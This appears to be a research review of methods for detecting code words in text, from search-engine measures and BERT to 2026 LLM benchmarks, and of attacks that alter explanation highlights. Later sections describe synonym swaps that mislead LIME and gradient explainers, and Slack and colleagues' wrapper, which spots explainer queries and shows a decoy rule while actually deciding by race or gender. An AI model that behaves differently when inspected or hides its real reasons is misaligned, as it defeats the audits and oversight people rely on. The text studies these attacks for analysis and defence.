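A decision tree classifies a sentence through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its sentence oddity is above a certain value. The tree did much better than any single measure because the measures fail on different sentences. Fong and colleagues had expected formal prose to be easier, but it was harder. They suggest this was partly because usage in 1961 differed from usage on the web pages of their own day.

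The substitution rule did not correct the article before the new word, so it turned "an agent will assist you" into "an vote will assist you", and "a copy was released" into "a object was released". A fluent English speaker would not make these mistakes in a coded message. Such phrases are rare on the web, which made these substitutions easy to catch and probably raised the detection rate.

The software also had to test only the first noun in each sentence, because the substitute was always there. In a real message, it would have to test every noun. If each test has a false positive rate of 11 per cent and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sentence with three nouns is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 per cent.

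Using a search engine also caused problems. Each measure took many hours to run on the test set, and an agency would be unlikely to want to send intercepted sentences to Yahoo. The counts were also unreliable, since Google reported about six times as many pages as Yahoo for the phrase "chase the dog". However, Fong and colleagues repeated almost all of the tests with Microsoft's search engine and got essentially the same results.

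### From sentences to messages

Fong and colleagues recognised that false positives were the main obstacle. If one sentence in a million contains a substitution, a detector with a false positive rate of 10 per cent will wrongly flag about 100,000 sentences for every one that contains a substitution. They therefore proposed judging whole messages, which they assumed to be ten sentences long. If a single flagged sentence makes a message suspicious, 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of messages without substitutions will be flagged. They proposed requiring three flagged sentences, and wrote that this would lower the false positive rate to around 1.2 per cent.

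The figure appears to be wrong. If errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that an innocent message has at least three flagged sentences is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.070$$

This gives a false-alarm rate of 7.0 per cent, nearly six times the published rate. Requiring four flagged sentences gives 1.3 per cent, so the published figure may reflect an off-by-one error. In a million innocent messages, the published rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms, compared with 70,000 at 7.0 per cent.

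A stricter rule also misses more coded messages. If three of a message's ten sentences contain a substitution and the software detects each with a probability of 90 per cent, the message has an 86 per cent chance of reaching three flagged sentences, counting false alarms on the other seven, but only a 42 per cent chance of reaching four. Fong and colleagues put the chance of missing a coded message at one in ten billion when a single flagged sentence is enough, but that figure holds only if all ten sentences contain substitutions.

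Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. When Fong and colleagues looked through 100 Enron sentences, about a third of the mistakes came from original sentences that were ungrammatical or very short. People who write one such sentence usually write several, so their messages would reach the threshold repeatedly, probably pushing the share of innocent messages flagged above 7 per cent.

They also proposed colouring the suspected words so that an analyst could judge them faster. The substituted word would then be highlighted as evidence, so a sender who chose "campaign" to avoid attention would have drawn attention to it. The highlight would be faithful, because the detector had relied on how badly the word fitted, but it would not tell the analyst what the word stood for. And if substitutions were as rare as one sentence in a million, the analyst would see about 100,000 false alarms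 for each real substitution, and might soon stop looking at the coloured words.

Fong and colleagues thought watchlists might even make illicit groups easier to find, because such groups have to react to them and innocent people don't. That assumption may have been fair for office email, but it is a poor one for social media, where sex educators and others disguise lawful words they expect platforms to suppress.

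### Which word is the substitute?

Software has to locate a substituted word before it can highlight it. Agarwal and Sureka (2017), in *Investigating the Application of Common-Sense Knowledge-Base for Identifying Term Obfuscation*, tried to do this with ConceptNet, a free database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is a" and "used for". Their software picks out the content words of a sentence and counts the links on the shortest path between each pair. It then leaves out each word in turn. The likely substitute is the word whose absence leaves the others closest together.

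In one example, "flower" replaces "bomb" in "We will attack the airport with flower". "Attack" and "airport" are 2.5 links apart on average (the path can differ by direction), and "flower" is 3 links from each. Leaving out "flower" therefore leaves two words 2.5 links apart, while leaving out either of the others leaves two words 3 links apart. The software correctly picks "flower", but by a margin of only half a link.

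Many paths have little to do with common sense. One ran from "shoot" to "president" through "fire" and "orange". "Bomb" and "blast" came out 3 links apart, the same distance as "pen" and "blood", because the database had no path from "blast" back to "bomb" and the software used a default value instead.

Agarwal and Sureka made their test sentences much as Fong and colleagues had. The software identified the substituted word in 573 of 740 Brown sentences (77.4 per cent) and in 16 of 22 examples from earlier papers. For Enron, they report an accuracy of 62.9 per cent, but their count of 629 correct out of 1,191 is 52.8 per cent. Excluding the 125 sentences that had too few content words to analyse raises this figure only to 59.0 per cent. Most sentences had two to six content words, so a random guess would have been right between a sixth and a half of the time.

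Every test sentence contained a substitution, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate, and the software marks a word as suspect even when none has been substituted. An agency could therefore use the method only after another detector had flagged a sentence as suspicious. On emails like Enron's, it would then highlight the wrong word, or none, almost half the time.

### A language model trained on altered emails

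BERT learned by predicting missing words from the text on both sides, so it can judge whether a word fits its context without a search engine. In *Code Word Detection in Fraud Investigations using a Deep-Learning Approach*, van der Zee, Scholtes and colleagues (2021) tested whether this would help fraud investigators. They replaced the first noun in half of 54,000 Enron sentences and fine-tuned BERT on most of the 54,000. For the final test, they replaced the first noun in 400 of another 6,000 sentences, using substitutes from a separate list so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

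Their abstract says that such models can "reliably" detect code words, with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the detector finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score of 0.9 comes from a set in which half of the sentences contained a substitute. BERT found 84 per cent of the substitutes in that set, and 95 per cent of the sentences it flagged did contain one. In the final test it again found 84 per cent, but only 59 per cent of the sentences it flagged contained a substitute, which gives an F1 of 0.69.

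Judging by both sets of figures, BERT wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of ordinary sentences in each test. The model had not become any worse between the tests, but the final one had far more ordinary sentences. If one sentence in a million contained a substitution, the same model would raise roughly 40,000 false alarms for each substitute it had a chance to find. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between sets with different shares of coded text, and a score from a balanced set is a poor guide to how well a model would work for triage.

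Context clearly helped. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases found 49 per cent of the substitutes in the final test, and 12 per cent of its flags were correct. But van der Zee and colleagues found that BERT also reacted to misspellings, foreign words and scanning errors, and concluded that they had built a general detector of unexpected language. The false positive rate could be much higher on intercepted messages than on office emails, because intercepted messages may contain a lot of slang, bad typing and mixed languages.

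### Finding euphemisms in drug forums

A euphemism is a code word whose hidden meaning a wider community shares. Because many people use it, software can look for it across many posts instead of judging one sentence. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, did this with real posts in which users had chosen the code words themselves. One of their three collections held 1,271,907 posts from Reddit forums about drugs and online black markets.

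The software starts from plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs, and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every sentence that contains one of the terms and blanks the term out.
2. It asks BERT, adapted to the language of the forum, to fill the blank. If none of BERT's five best guesses is a term on the list, the software discards the sentence.
3. For every other word in BERT's vocabulary, it adds up the probabilities that the word fills the remaining blanks.
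4. It ranks the words by their totals and gives the list to a moderator.

Discarding sentences matters because many contexts carry no information. "Why is it so hard to find" could end with a drug, a job or a person, whereas a sentence about a former addict narrows the choice to a few substances. The total for a candidate word $c$ is

$$w_c=\sum_{m}h_{c,m}$$

where $h_{c,m}$ is the probability that BERT gives the word in the blanked sentence $m$.

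At best, 40 to 45 per cent of the top 20 candidates appeared on reference lists of known euphemisms. Some of the others were real euphemisms that the lists had missed. This is useful to a moderator, who can check 20 words in a few minutes, and Zhu and colleagues report that their method did much better than earlier ones. They could not measure recall, because some listed euphemisms never occurred in the posts and others, such as "chicken", may have occurred only in their ordinary sense.

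Working out what a euphemism stands for was harder. Given a sentence with the term blanked out and a list of 33 drug names, the classifier chose the right name 24 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random guess. The software improves on this by pooling its answers across all the sentences that contain the same euphemism.

These methods need a community large enough to use both the plain word and the euphemism in similar sentences. Two men who always write "wedding" when they mean "attack" produce too little text and never use the plain word. An agency could take sentences about attacks from other sources and look for words that fill the same blanks, but the word for any other event with a date and a place could also fit.

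### Language models on real coded posts

Two experiments from 2026 tested general language models on disguises that real people had written. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, of which 900 contained coded language. Some customers who don't want to criticise a restaurant openly hide the complaint in the sound of the words. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper eat". Wan and colleagues gave each model a definition and some examples, and asked whether a review contained coded language:

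| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

These reviews contained far more coded language than usual. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews not selected for codes, they found coded language in only 19, or 0.35 per cent. DeepSeek's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the uncoded reviews in the benchmark. If coded language were as rare as in the unselected reviews, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, because the benchmark includes uncoded reviews found by searching for coded phrases, which are harder to classify than ordinary reviews.

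Not all of the codes hid a complaint. The most frequent, which appeared 102 times, was a cute spelling of a common grammatical word. Of the 184 different coded expressions, 111 appeared only once, so a fixed list would quickly go out of date. Wan and colleagues found most of the 900 reviews by searching for known expressions and adding any new ones they came across, so they probably missed the most original codes.

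Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two people annotate 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a social network. The annotators found coded language in 44.8 per cent of them, a high share because the researchers had deliberately included posts with likely terms. The models had to sort the posts and also mark the coded phrases, which is what a program that highlights suspicious words would have to do. They also received descriptions of 11 kinds of disguise. Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the test on 800 of the Chinese reviews, about half of them coded:

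| Model | English posts sorted correctly | Coded phrases found in English | Chinese reviews sorted correctly | Coded phrases found in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 62% | 70% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 83% | 59% | 63% | 24% |

Highlighting is evidently harder than sorting. Even in English, the models missed more than a third of the coded phrases, and 28 or 29 per cent of the phrases they marked did not match any the annotators marked. The scoring was lenient, since a phrase could count as a match if it overlapped the annotators' version by half.

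The descriptions of disguises raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the English posts from 79 to 84 per cent and helped it find more of the coded phrases, but a larger share of the phrases it marked were wrong. Firoozfar and colleagues advise against using the results for automatic enforcement, partly because people also use coded language to protect themselves.

GPT-5.4 caught 94 per cent of the English posts with altered spellings. It did worst, at 71 per cent, on posts in which an existing word or sign had acquired a new meaning. This category is the closest to using "wedding" for "attack", but a community had already adopted these meanings. A model's training data may therefore include them, but could not include a meaning that two people agreed on last week.

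### When people choose words that fit

Fong and colleagues attributed about a third of the mistakes they inspected to substitutes that happened to fit their sentences. In their example, "the results are quite poor" becomes "the conditions are quite poor". Both nouns fit and are almost equally common, so neither a person nor a program has much evidence of the change. The replacement rule produced such sentences only by chance, but a person who wants to hide something would look for them.

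A detector should flag a disguised sentence that reads exactly like an ordinary one only as often as it flags ordinary sentences. For such sentences, the decision tree's detection rate on Enron emails would fall from 95 per cent to 11. The rate for real substitutes would be somewhere between the two, but these experiments do not show where. Fong and colleagues point out that people under stress or in a hurry may choose substitutes badly, so the detection rate might be higher for telephone calls than for emails written at leisure.

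Changing several words can make a sentence less suspicious than changing one. Agarwal and Sureka's software correctly picked out "alcohol", which replaces "bomb", in "the alcohol is in position". Fong and colleagues mention a version they had not tested, "The alcohol is in the bar", which also changes the place, so all the words fit together. A cover story can make a whole message consistent in the same way, and in a sentence such as "The wedding is on Friday", BERT would probably have predicted the word "wedding".

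People chose the substituted words in the forum posts, reviews and captions for their own purposes, so these texts avoid the problem of artificial disguises. But because strangers had to be able to work out what the words meant, the 2026 scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on private codes, which don't need to leave clues for outsiders.

A fairer experiment would have pairs of volunteers agree on a cover story and then use it to discuss a secret over several weeks. Researchers should compare these messages with real correspondence on the same subject as the cover story. If the cover story is a wedding and the real messages are office emails, the software may only be detecting the topic of weddings. Researchers could then set the cutoff so that the software flags very few of the real messages, and count how many of the coded ones it still finds.

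Such an experiment should also test whole series of messages, since a cover story like Naseer's becomes harder to believe as it goes on. Fong and colleagues left groups of messages for later work. Skillicorn's method compares messages with one another, but the tests in his slides use only artificial word counts rather than real sentences.

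## Experiments on changing the highlights through the text alone

Senders use code words and padding to keep a message from reaching an analyst. If it reaches one anyway, they might still benefit from highlights that fall on the wrong words. Several groups of researchers have tried to cause this by rewriting texts so that a classifier gives the same verdict but an explainer marks different words. Changing a few words was often enough, but some of the change the researchers recorded came from noise in the explainer or from the way they compared highlights.

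### Same label, different highlights

Let $x$ be a message of $n$ words, $y(x)$ the label a classifier gives it, and $A(x)$ the list of weights an explainer assigns to its words. The attacker looks for a rewritten message $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; d\bigl(A(x'),A(x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y(x')=y(x),\quad s(x',x)\ge\delta,\quad c(x',x)\le\epsilon n$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two sets of weights, $s$ is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, and $c$ is the number of words changed. The papers set the limits $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ differently, and some use only one. All of them require the label to stay the same, because a change in the reasons would be unsurprising if the label had changed too.

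A message has too many possible versions to try them all. Ten words with 15 possible replacements each give about 1.1 trillion versions, counting those that keep some of the original words. The researchers therefore change one word at a time and keep each swap that moves the weights further from their original values.

### Synonyms against three kinds of highlight

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran such a search on five collections of news articles and reviews. They used six types of neural network, three of which were transformers, and three kinds of highlight. Two of these were attention weights and plain gradients, which the field calls saliency. The third, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input $b$, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the slopes along the way:

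$$A_i=\sum_j (x_{ji}-b_{ji})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_{ji}}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula $x_{ji}$ is the $j$-th of the numbers that represent word $i$, and $f$ is the model's score for the label.

The search works like this:

1. It blanks out each word in turn and records how much the weights change. Words that cause a large change go to the front of the queue.
2. For each word in the queue, it takes the 15 nearest words from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together. It skips function words such as "the" and rejects replacements that are a different part of speech.
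3. It tries each replacement, discards any that changes the label, and keeps the one that moves the weights furthest.
4. It stops when it has changed the permitted share of the words.

Ivankay and colleagues compared the weights before and after changing the text using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In one example, a news item reported that Romanians had pitched a military base to Donald Rumsfeld. The search changed "location" to "places", "Romania" to "Rumania" and "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton". The correlation was −0.07, so the old and new weights had almost no linear relationship, while the model's confidence that the item was world news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

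The search was supposed to use only synonyms, but "Clinton" is not a synonym for "Rumsfeld". This substitution would misinform a newspaper reader and might send the recipient of a covert message to the wrong person.

The attack worked on all the models and all three kinds of highlight, and the search consistently did better than random synonyms. No type of network was clearly more robust when the highlights came from gradients, but attention weights in transformers seemed harder to change. Ivankay and colleagues also found that the search was only slightly weaker when it took the words in random order, but much weaker when it picked synonyms at random. The attack therefore depends mainly on trying replacements and checking how the highlights change, which a target of collection cannot do.

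Two further tests are closer to a target's situation. In the first, Ivankay and colleagues rewrote texts to mislead one model and explainer, then tested the same texts on others. With about a tenth of the words changed, some of these attacks lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. They were still much less effective than attacks made directly on the model being tested.

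In the second test, they listed the replacements the search had used most often on half of the texts and applied them mechanically to the other half. This method needs no queries while the text is being written, and it also reduced the correlations. But the lists include replacing "oil" with "tar" and "great" with "whopping", and a letter full of such changes would read very strangely. A detector of substituted words might even flag it. The lists also came from the same collections as the texts they were tested on, and a target has no comparable sample of an agency's material.

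### Fluent swaps and misspellings

To make the rewritten texts less odd, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, had a small relative of BERT suggest replacements that fit the sentence. Their earlier method had turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 between the old and new weights. The new method produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05.

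They also changed the measure of success, dividing the change in the highlights by the change in the text:

$$k(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{d\bigl(A(x'),A(x)\bigr)}{d_s(x',x)}$$

A high ratio means that a small change in wording, $d_s$, changed the highlights a lot. The ratio was 30 for "hit" and 1.1 for "newspaper". Over the whole range of rewriting tested, the new method raised the ratio by 30 to 50 per cent for most combinations of model and explainer when $d_s$ measured the change in meaning.

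However, a model that fills gaps suggests words that fit the context, even if they change the meaning. In a sports report, "the week" became "the playoffs" and "the streak" became "the Steelers", yet the software gave the two versions a score of 0.97 for similarity in meaning. The model could also replace "Friday" with "Monday", which would leave a message fluent but with the wrong day.

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, compared four ways of altering a text. They took 872 sentences from film reviews, a transformer that classified them as positive or negative, and highlights from integrated gradients. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the highlights changed by more than a set amount:

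| Change to the sentence | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks | Sentences whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% | 4.3% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% | 9.0% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% | 1.2% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% | 5.5% |

The 86 per cent needs careful reading, because the misspellings targeted the most highlighted word. In one sentence, "astounding" became "astoumding". If the model no longer recognises its main evidence, it has to rely on other words, and a faithful highlight should move to them. The deletions targeted the least highlighted words and had the lowest success rate, so some of the gap between the two rows reflects which words the researchers attacked.

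For example, suppose a crude model flags any message that contains "parcel" or "Marta". When a message contains both, SHAP gives each word a value of ½. If the sender writes "package" instead of "parcel", the model still flags the message, but "Marta" now gets a value of 1. Both sets of highlights are correct, even though they differ a great deal.

The first paper by Ivankay and colleagues nevertheless concludes from the changed highlights that the explanations lack faithfulness. This conclusion assumes that a classifier must have similar reasons for giving similar texts the same label. Deleting the highlighted words from both versions and checking whether the label changes would help to show whether the explainer or the classifier was unstable. The difference matters to analysts because they can replace an unstable explainer without retraining the classifier.

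### Noise in LIME

LIME makes its altered copies of a message at random, so its highlights can vary between runs on the same text. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation before attempting an attack. They varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the results with the explanation LIME gives at its default of 5,000. On average, the explanations differed by 16 per cent for descriptions of medical symptoms, 18 per cent for tweets and 28.5 per cent for film reviews. The reviews were by far the longest texts, and LIME needs more copies to explain a long text reliably. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on LIME for using only 500 copies, which they say greatly overstated the instability.

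Their own attack leaves the most highlighted words alone, so it avoids the problem with the misspellings. It changes up to a tenth of the words in a text, or three words in a very short one. In their main example, a patient wrote that a rash "gets" worse in the winter and that he has to moisturise more "regularly". After they changed these words to "becomes" and "consistently", the model's diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint" (from "joint pain") fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking. Software that marked only the top five words would have stopped marking "joint", although it was still in the text.

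The average effect was smaller. The next table gives the share of top-ranked words that kept their place among the top few, averaged over the three transformers that Burger and colleagues tested:

| Texts | Top words counted | LIME run again, text unchanged | Random swaps | Chosen swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Tweets | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

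Across all texts and models, the attack pushed out about 27 per cent of the top words, but rerunning LIME alone pushed out about 15 per cent. If the two effects add up, more than half of the apparent damage is noise. For tweets, random swaps worked nearly as well as carefully chosen ones.

The search may also overstate the effect of its swaps. It keeps whichever swap gives the largest change, and with a noisy explainer some of those changes will be due to chance. If an agency then ran LIME again on the finished message, part of the effect could disappear.

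An agency can reduce the noise by running LIME several times and highlighting only the words that keep coming up. Fixing the random numbers so that LIME always gives the same answer would hide the noise from the analyst without making the answer more accurate.

### How the choice of measure exaggerates fragility

Two later papers from the same group examine how researchers decide that highlights have changed. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give the example of a patient with heartburn. They changed "a lot" to "a lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked". These are LIME's six top words before and after:

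| Place | Original | Rewritten | Share of words in common down to this place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn | 1 |
| 2 | eat | choking | 1/2 |
| 3 | vomit | puked | 1/3 |
| 4 | choking | eat | 3/4 |
| 5 | feel | like | 3/5 |
| 6 | lot | pain | 1/2 |

The 2023 attack used rank-biased overlap, which averages the last column and gives the most weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO}(A,B,p)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

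$A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in list $A$, and $k$ is the length of the list. With $p=0.5$, the first place gets half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and so on. The six rows add up to 0.74, and the full lists score 0.75, so the two explanations are fairly similar on this measure. They score 0.10 on another measure, which the paper calls Kendall's tau.

The low score mostly reflects an unusual definition of Kendall's tau. The formula Burger and colleagues print counts the places where two lists have different words, whereas the usual tau depends on how many pairs of words have switched order. If the first of ten words drops to the bottom and the others each move up one place, all ten places differ, so the similarity under this formula is zero. But only 9 of the 45 pairs have switched order, so the usual tau is 0.6.

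Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, then corrected for synonyms. If "puked" replaces "vomit" in a text and LIME marks it in much the same place, a reader learns the same thing, but most measures record a lost word and a new one. They counted such pairs as partial matches, depending on how close the two words are in meaning. For the texts about symptoms, with success defined as pushing similarity down to 50 per cent, the share of successful attacks changed as follows:

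| Measure | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Count of differing places | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index (share of words in common) | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total distance words move) | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.7$ | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

Nearly every attack on LIME appears to succeed when measured with the uncorrected Jaccard index, but hardly any do once the index is corrected. Rank-biased overlap is much less sensitive to the correction at low values of $p$, and on that measure at most about a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

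The correction may go too far. Burger and colleagues applied it to attacks aimed at the uncorrected measures, so a search aimed at the corrected ones might find better swaps. They also judged closeness in meaning with simple word vectors, which they acknowledge assign some similarity even to unrelated words such as "good" and "frog". They had only 50 attacks for each measure and threshold. Still, the results give good reason to distrust any single success rate for attacks on highlights, including the 86 per cent for misspellings.

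Pushing the similarity lower also garbles the text. In another example, a single swap, which turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers", lowered the similarity to 60 per cent. Reaching 30 per cent took seven swaps, after which the patient's complaint about the pills read "don't appears to aiding much". Even then, the attack had reordered only minor words, and LIME still ranked "headaches", the one obvious piece of evidence, first, with more than ten times the weight of the next word.

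Explainers also disagree when nobody is attacking them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An agency that ran two explainers and treated disagreement as a sign of tampering would therefore get constant false alarms. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices hidden in each method, such as what counts as a missing word, and recommend reporting those choices with every explanation.

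### Why gradient highlights move

The best-known account of why explanations shift so easily comes from work on images. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. They could turn the network's explanation into any other picture they chose while keeping its output approximately the same.

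Their account is geometric. If every pixel is a dimension, all the images that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it, like a pole standing at right angles to a hillside. An attacker who wants to keep the score has to move along the surface. On a flat surface the pole keeps pointing the same way, but on a curved one it turns. A step of length 1 around a circle of radius 100 turns it by about half a degree, while the same step around a circle of radius 1 turns it by 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit of this form for gradient-based explanations:

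$$\text{change in explanation}\;\le\;C\times\text{curvature}\times\text{distance along the surface}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If a network's surfaces are sharply curved, a tiny step can be enough to change the explanation completely.

This does not carry over directly to text, because words do not change in tiny steps. Most vectors do not correspond to any word, and Atmakuri and colleagues give this as the reason methods for attacking image explanations cannot simply be reused on language. Replacing a word is a jump, often a long one, and usually changes the score, so the new message is no longer on the same surface. In the "press" and "hit" example, confidence in the label fell from 0.99 to 0.95.

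The limit is also only an upper bound, so it allows a large change in the highlights after a long jump but doesn't guarantee that any available synonym will produce one. It doesn't apply to LIME, which does not use gradients. Given the geometry, it is unsurprising that gradient highlights on text are fragile, but experiments are needed to measure how fragile they are.

### Passages quoted by language models

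An agency that uses a general language model needs no separate explainer, because it can ask the model to quote the passages that led to its verdict and then highlight them. A program can search the message for each quotation and reject any that isn't there. This check guarantees that the sender wrote the highlighted words, but not that they influenced the verdict.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. Quotations that come after the verdict therefore can't have influenced it, although they may still correctly describe what did. If the model quotes first, the verdict can depend on the quotations, but the model may have already computed the verdict before it began to quote.

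The measurements from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence about quotations. Mayne and colleagues tested reasons written in prose, and the comparison of stated reasons with SHAP values used models that were barely better than chance. Firoozfar and colleagues had models mark phrases in real posts, but compared them with phrases marked by human annotators. That comparison shows how well the models agreed with people, but a phrase that no annotator marked may still be the one that influenced the model's output.

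A direct test would be to delete the quoted passage and rerun the model. Because deleting any passage may change the verdict, the test should also delete another passage of the same length for comparison. In an invented example with 100 flagged messages, deleting the quotation reverses 60 verdicts and deleting the other passage reverses 15. About 45 of the 60 reversals would then be due to the quotation in particular. Like leave-one-out, the test fails when either of two passages is enough for the verdict.

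The word-swapping experiments described above did not test attacks on quotations, and they used older, much smaller models. In the follow-up by Ivankay and colleagues, for example, no model had more than about 125 million adjustable numbers. Quotations may be harder to change with synonyms, because a model that quotes a whole sentence will probably still quote it after one word has changed. But they might be easier to influence in other ways, since the model reads the sender's text together with its own instructions.

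### What access the attacks need

The researchers disagree about how realistic these attacks are. Ivankay and colleagues call theirs a black-box attack because it uses only the model's outputs and explanations. Burger and colleagues say it assumes full access to the model, which they call unrealistic because outsiders often cannot see a model's parameters.

The search doesn't use the model's internals, but calculating plain or integrated gradients requires access to them. An attacker who wants to change gradient-based highlights must therefore have a copy of the model or use a service that returns highlights with every verdict. LIME needs only the model's scores, so anyone who can submit texts and see the scores can run it.

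| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Direct search by Ivankay and colleagues | The model's outputs and its highlights for every trial version |
| Transferred texts | Another model and explainer, trained on similar material |
| Precomputed word lists | Nothing at the time of writing, but many earlier searches on similar texts |
| Alterations by Atmakuri and colleagues | The model's outputs and, for integrated gradients, its internals |
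| Attack on LIME by Burger and colleagues | Scores for 1,500 to 4,500 altered copies of every trial version |

The attack on LIME took about three minutes of computing per tweet on the smallest model. That would be acceptable for someone with a single important message and a copy of the classifier. A target without a copy would have to use transferred texts or precomputed lists, and rely on the agency's model and explainer behaving like the ones used to produce them.

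### What a target would gain

A successful attack on the highlights leaves the message flagged by design, so it helps the target only if an analyst who would have opened the message now skips it. Suppose an analyst opens 70 per cent of flagged messages with the original highlights and 60 per cent with the altered ones. Out of 30 flagged messages, the analyst would read 18 instead of 21. These figures are again invented, and the benefit could be larger if analysts rely heavily on highlights or smaller if they read everything that reaches them.

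A target also needs revealing words to drop in the highlights and dull ones to rise, but the searches reward any change in the weights. Burger and colleagues tried their attack on tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. In one example, changing "think" to "thinking" raised the word from fifth place to first, but "liberals" fell only from first to second and "Israeli" only from third to fourth. A moderator shown the top five words would still have had a good idea of what the tweet was about. Slack and colleagues could choose which harmless feature an explainer displayed, but they controlled the model.

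An analyst can also read a short message in full almost as quickly as its highlighted words, so highlights matter more in long documents, where the analyst may skip whatever is unmarked. The film reviews were the longest texts in the LIME experiments, and their explanations varied most even without an attack, so an analyst working through long documents may already be getting unreliable highlights.

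A target who could test wording against the agency's classifier would gain more from changing the label than from changing the highlights. When Atmakuri and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, 9 per cent of the sentences changed label, so those sentences did not count as attacks on the explanation. A target would prefer those swaps if the new label were "innocent".

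## Hiding a model's real reasons by controlling the model or its training data

Whoever builds a classifier can decide in advance which words an explainer will highlight, while a target who rewrites a message has little control over this. In the best-known demonstration, Slack and colleagues made models that based their decisions only on race or gender, while LIME and SHAP attributed those decisions to something harmless. Other researchers have manipulated attention weights and gradients, and some have damaged a classifier through its training data alone. All of them worked on models they had set up for the purpose, so their results show what a dishonest supplier could do but not how often anyone does it.

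### A wrapper that recognises the explainer

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP make often look unlike anything a model receives in normal use, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues used this to build a wrapper around two models. One, $f$, is the rule the builder really wants to apply, and the other, $\psi$, is a harmless rule for show:

$$e(x)=r(x)\,f(x)+\bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)\,\psi(x)$$

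Here $r(x)$ is 1 if the input looks like real data and 0 if it looks like an explainer's copy. The builder gets $r$ by training a detector on a sample of real data and on copies altered the way the explainer would alter them. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which here takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The finished model $e$ returns the output of $f$ for real inputs and mostly returns the output of $\psi$ for the explainer's copies.

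The experiments used three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The real rule used only race for the defendants, the share of white residents for the communities and gender for the loan applicants. The harmless rule used only a decoy. For the defendants and the communities, this was an invented column unrelated to race, and for the loan applicants it was the loan rate as a percentage of income.

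| Records | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first | Agreement with the real rule, LIME wrapper | Agreement with the real rule, SHAP wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42.

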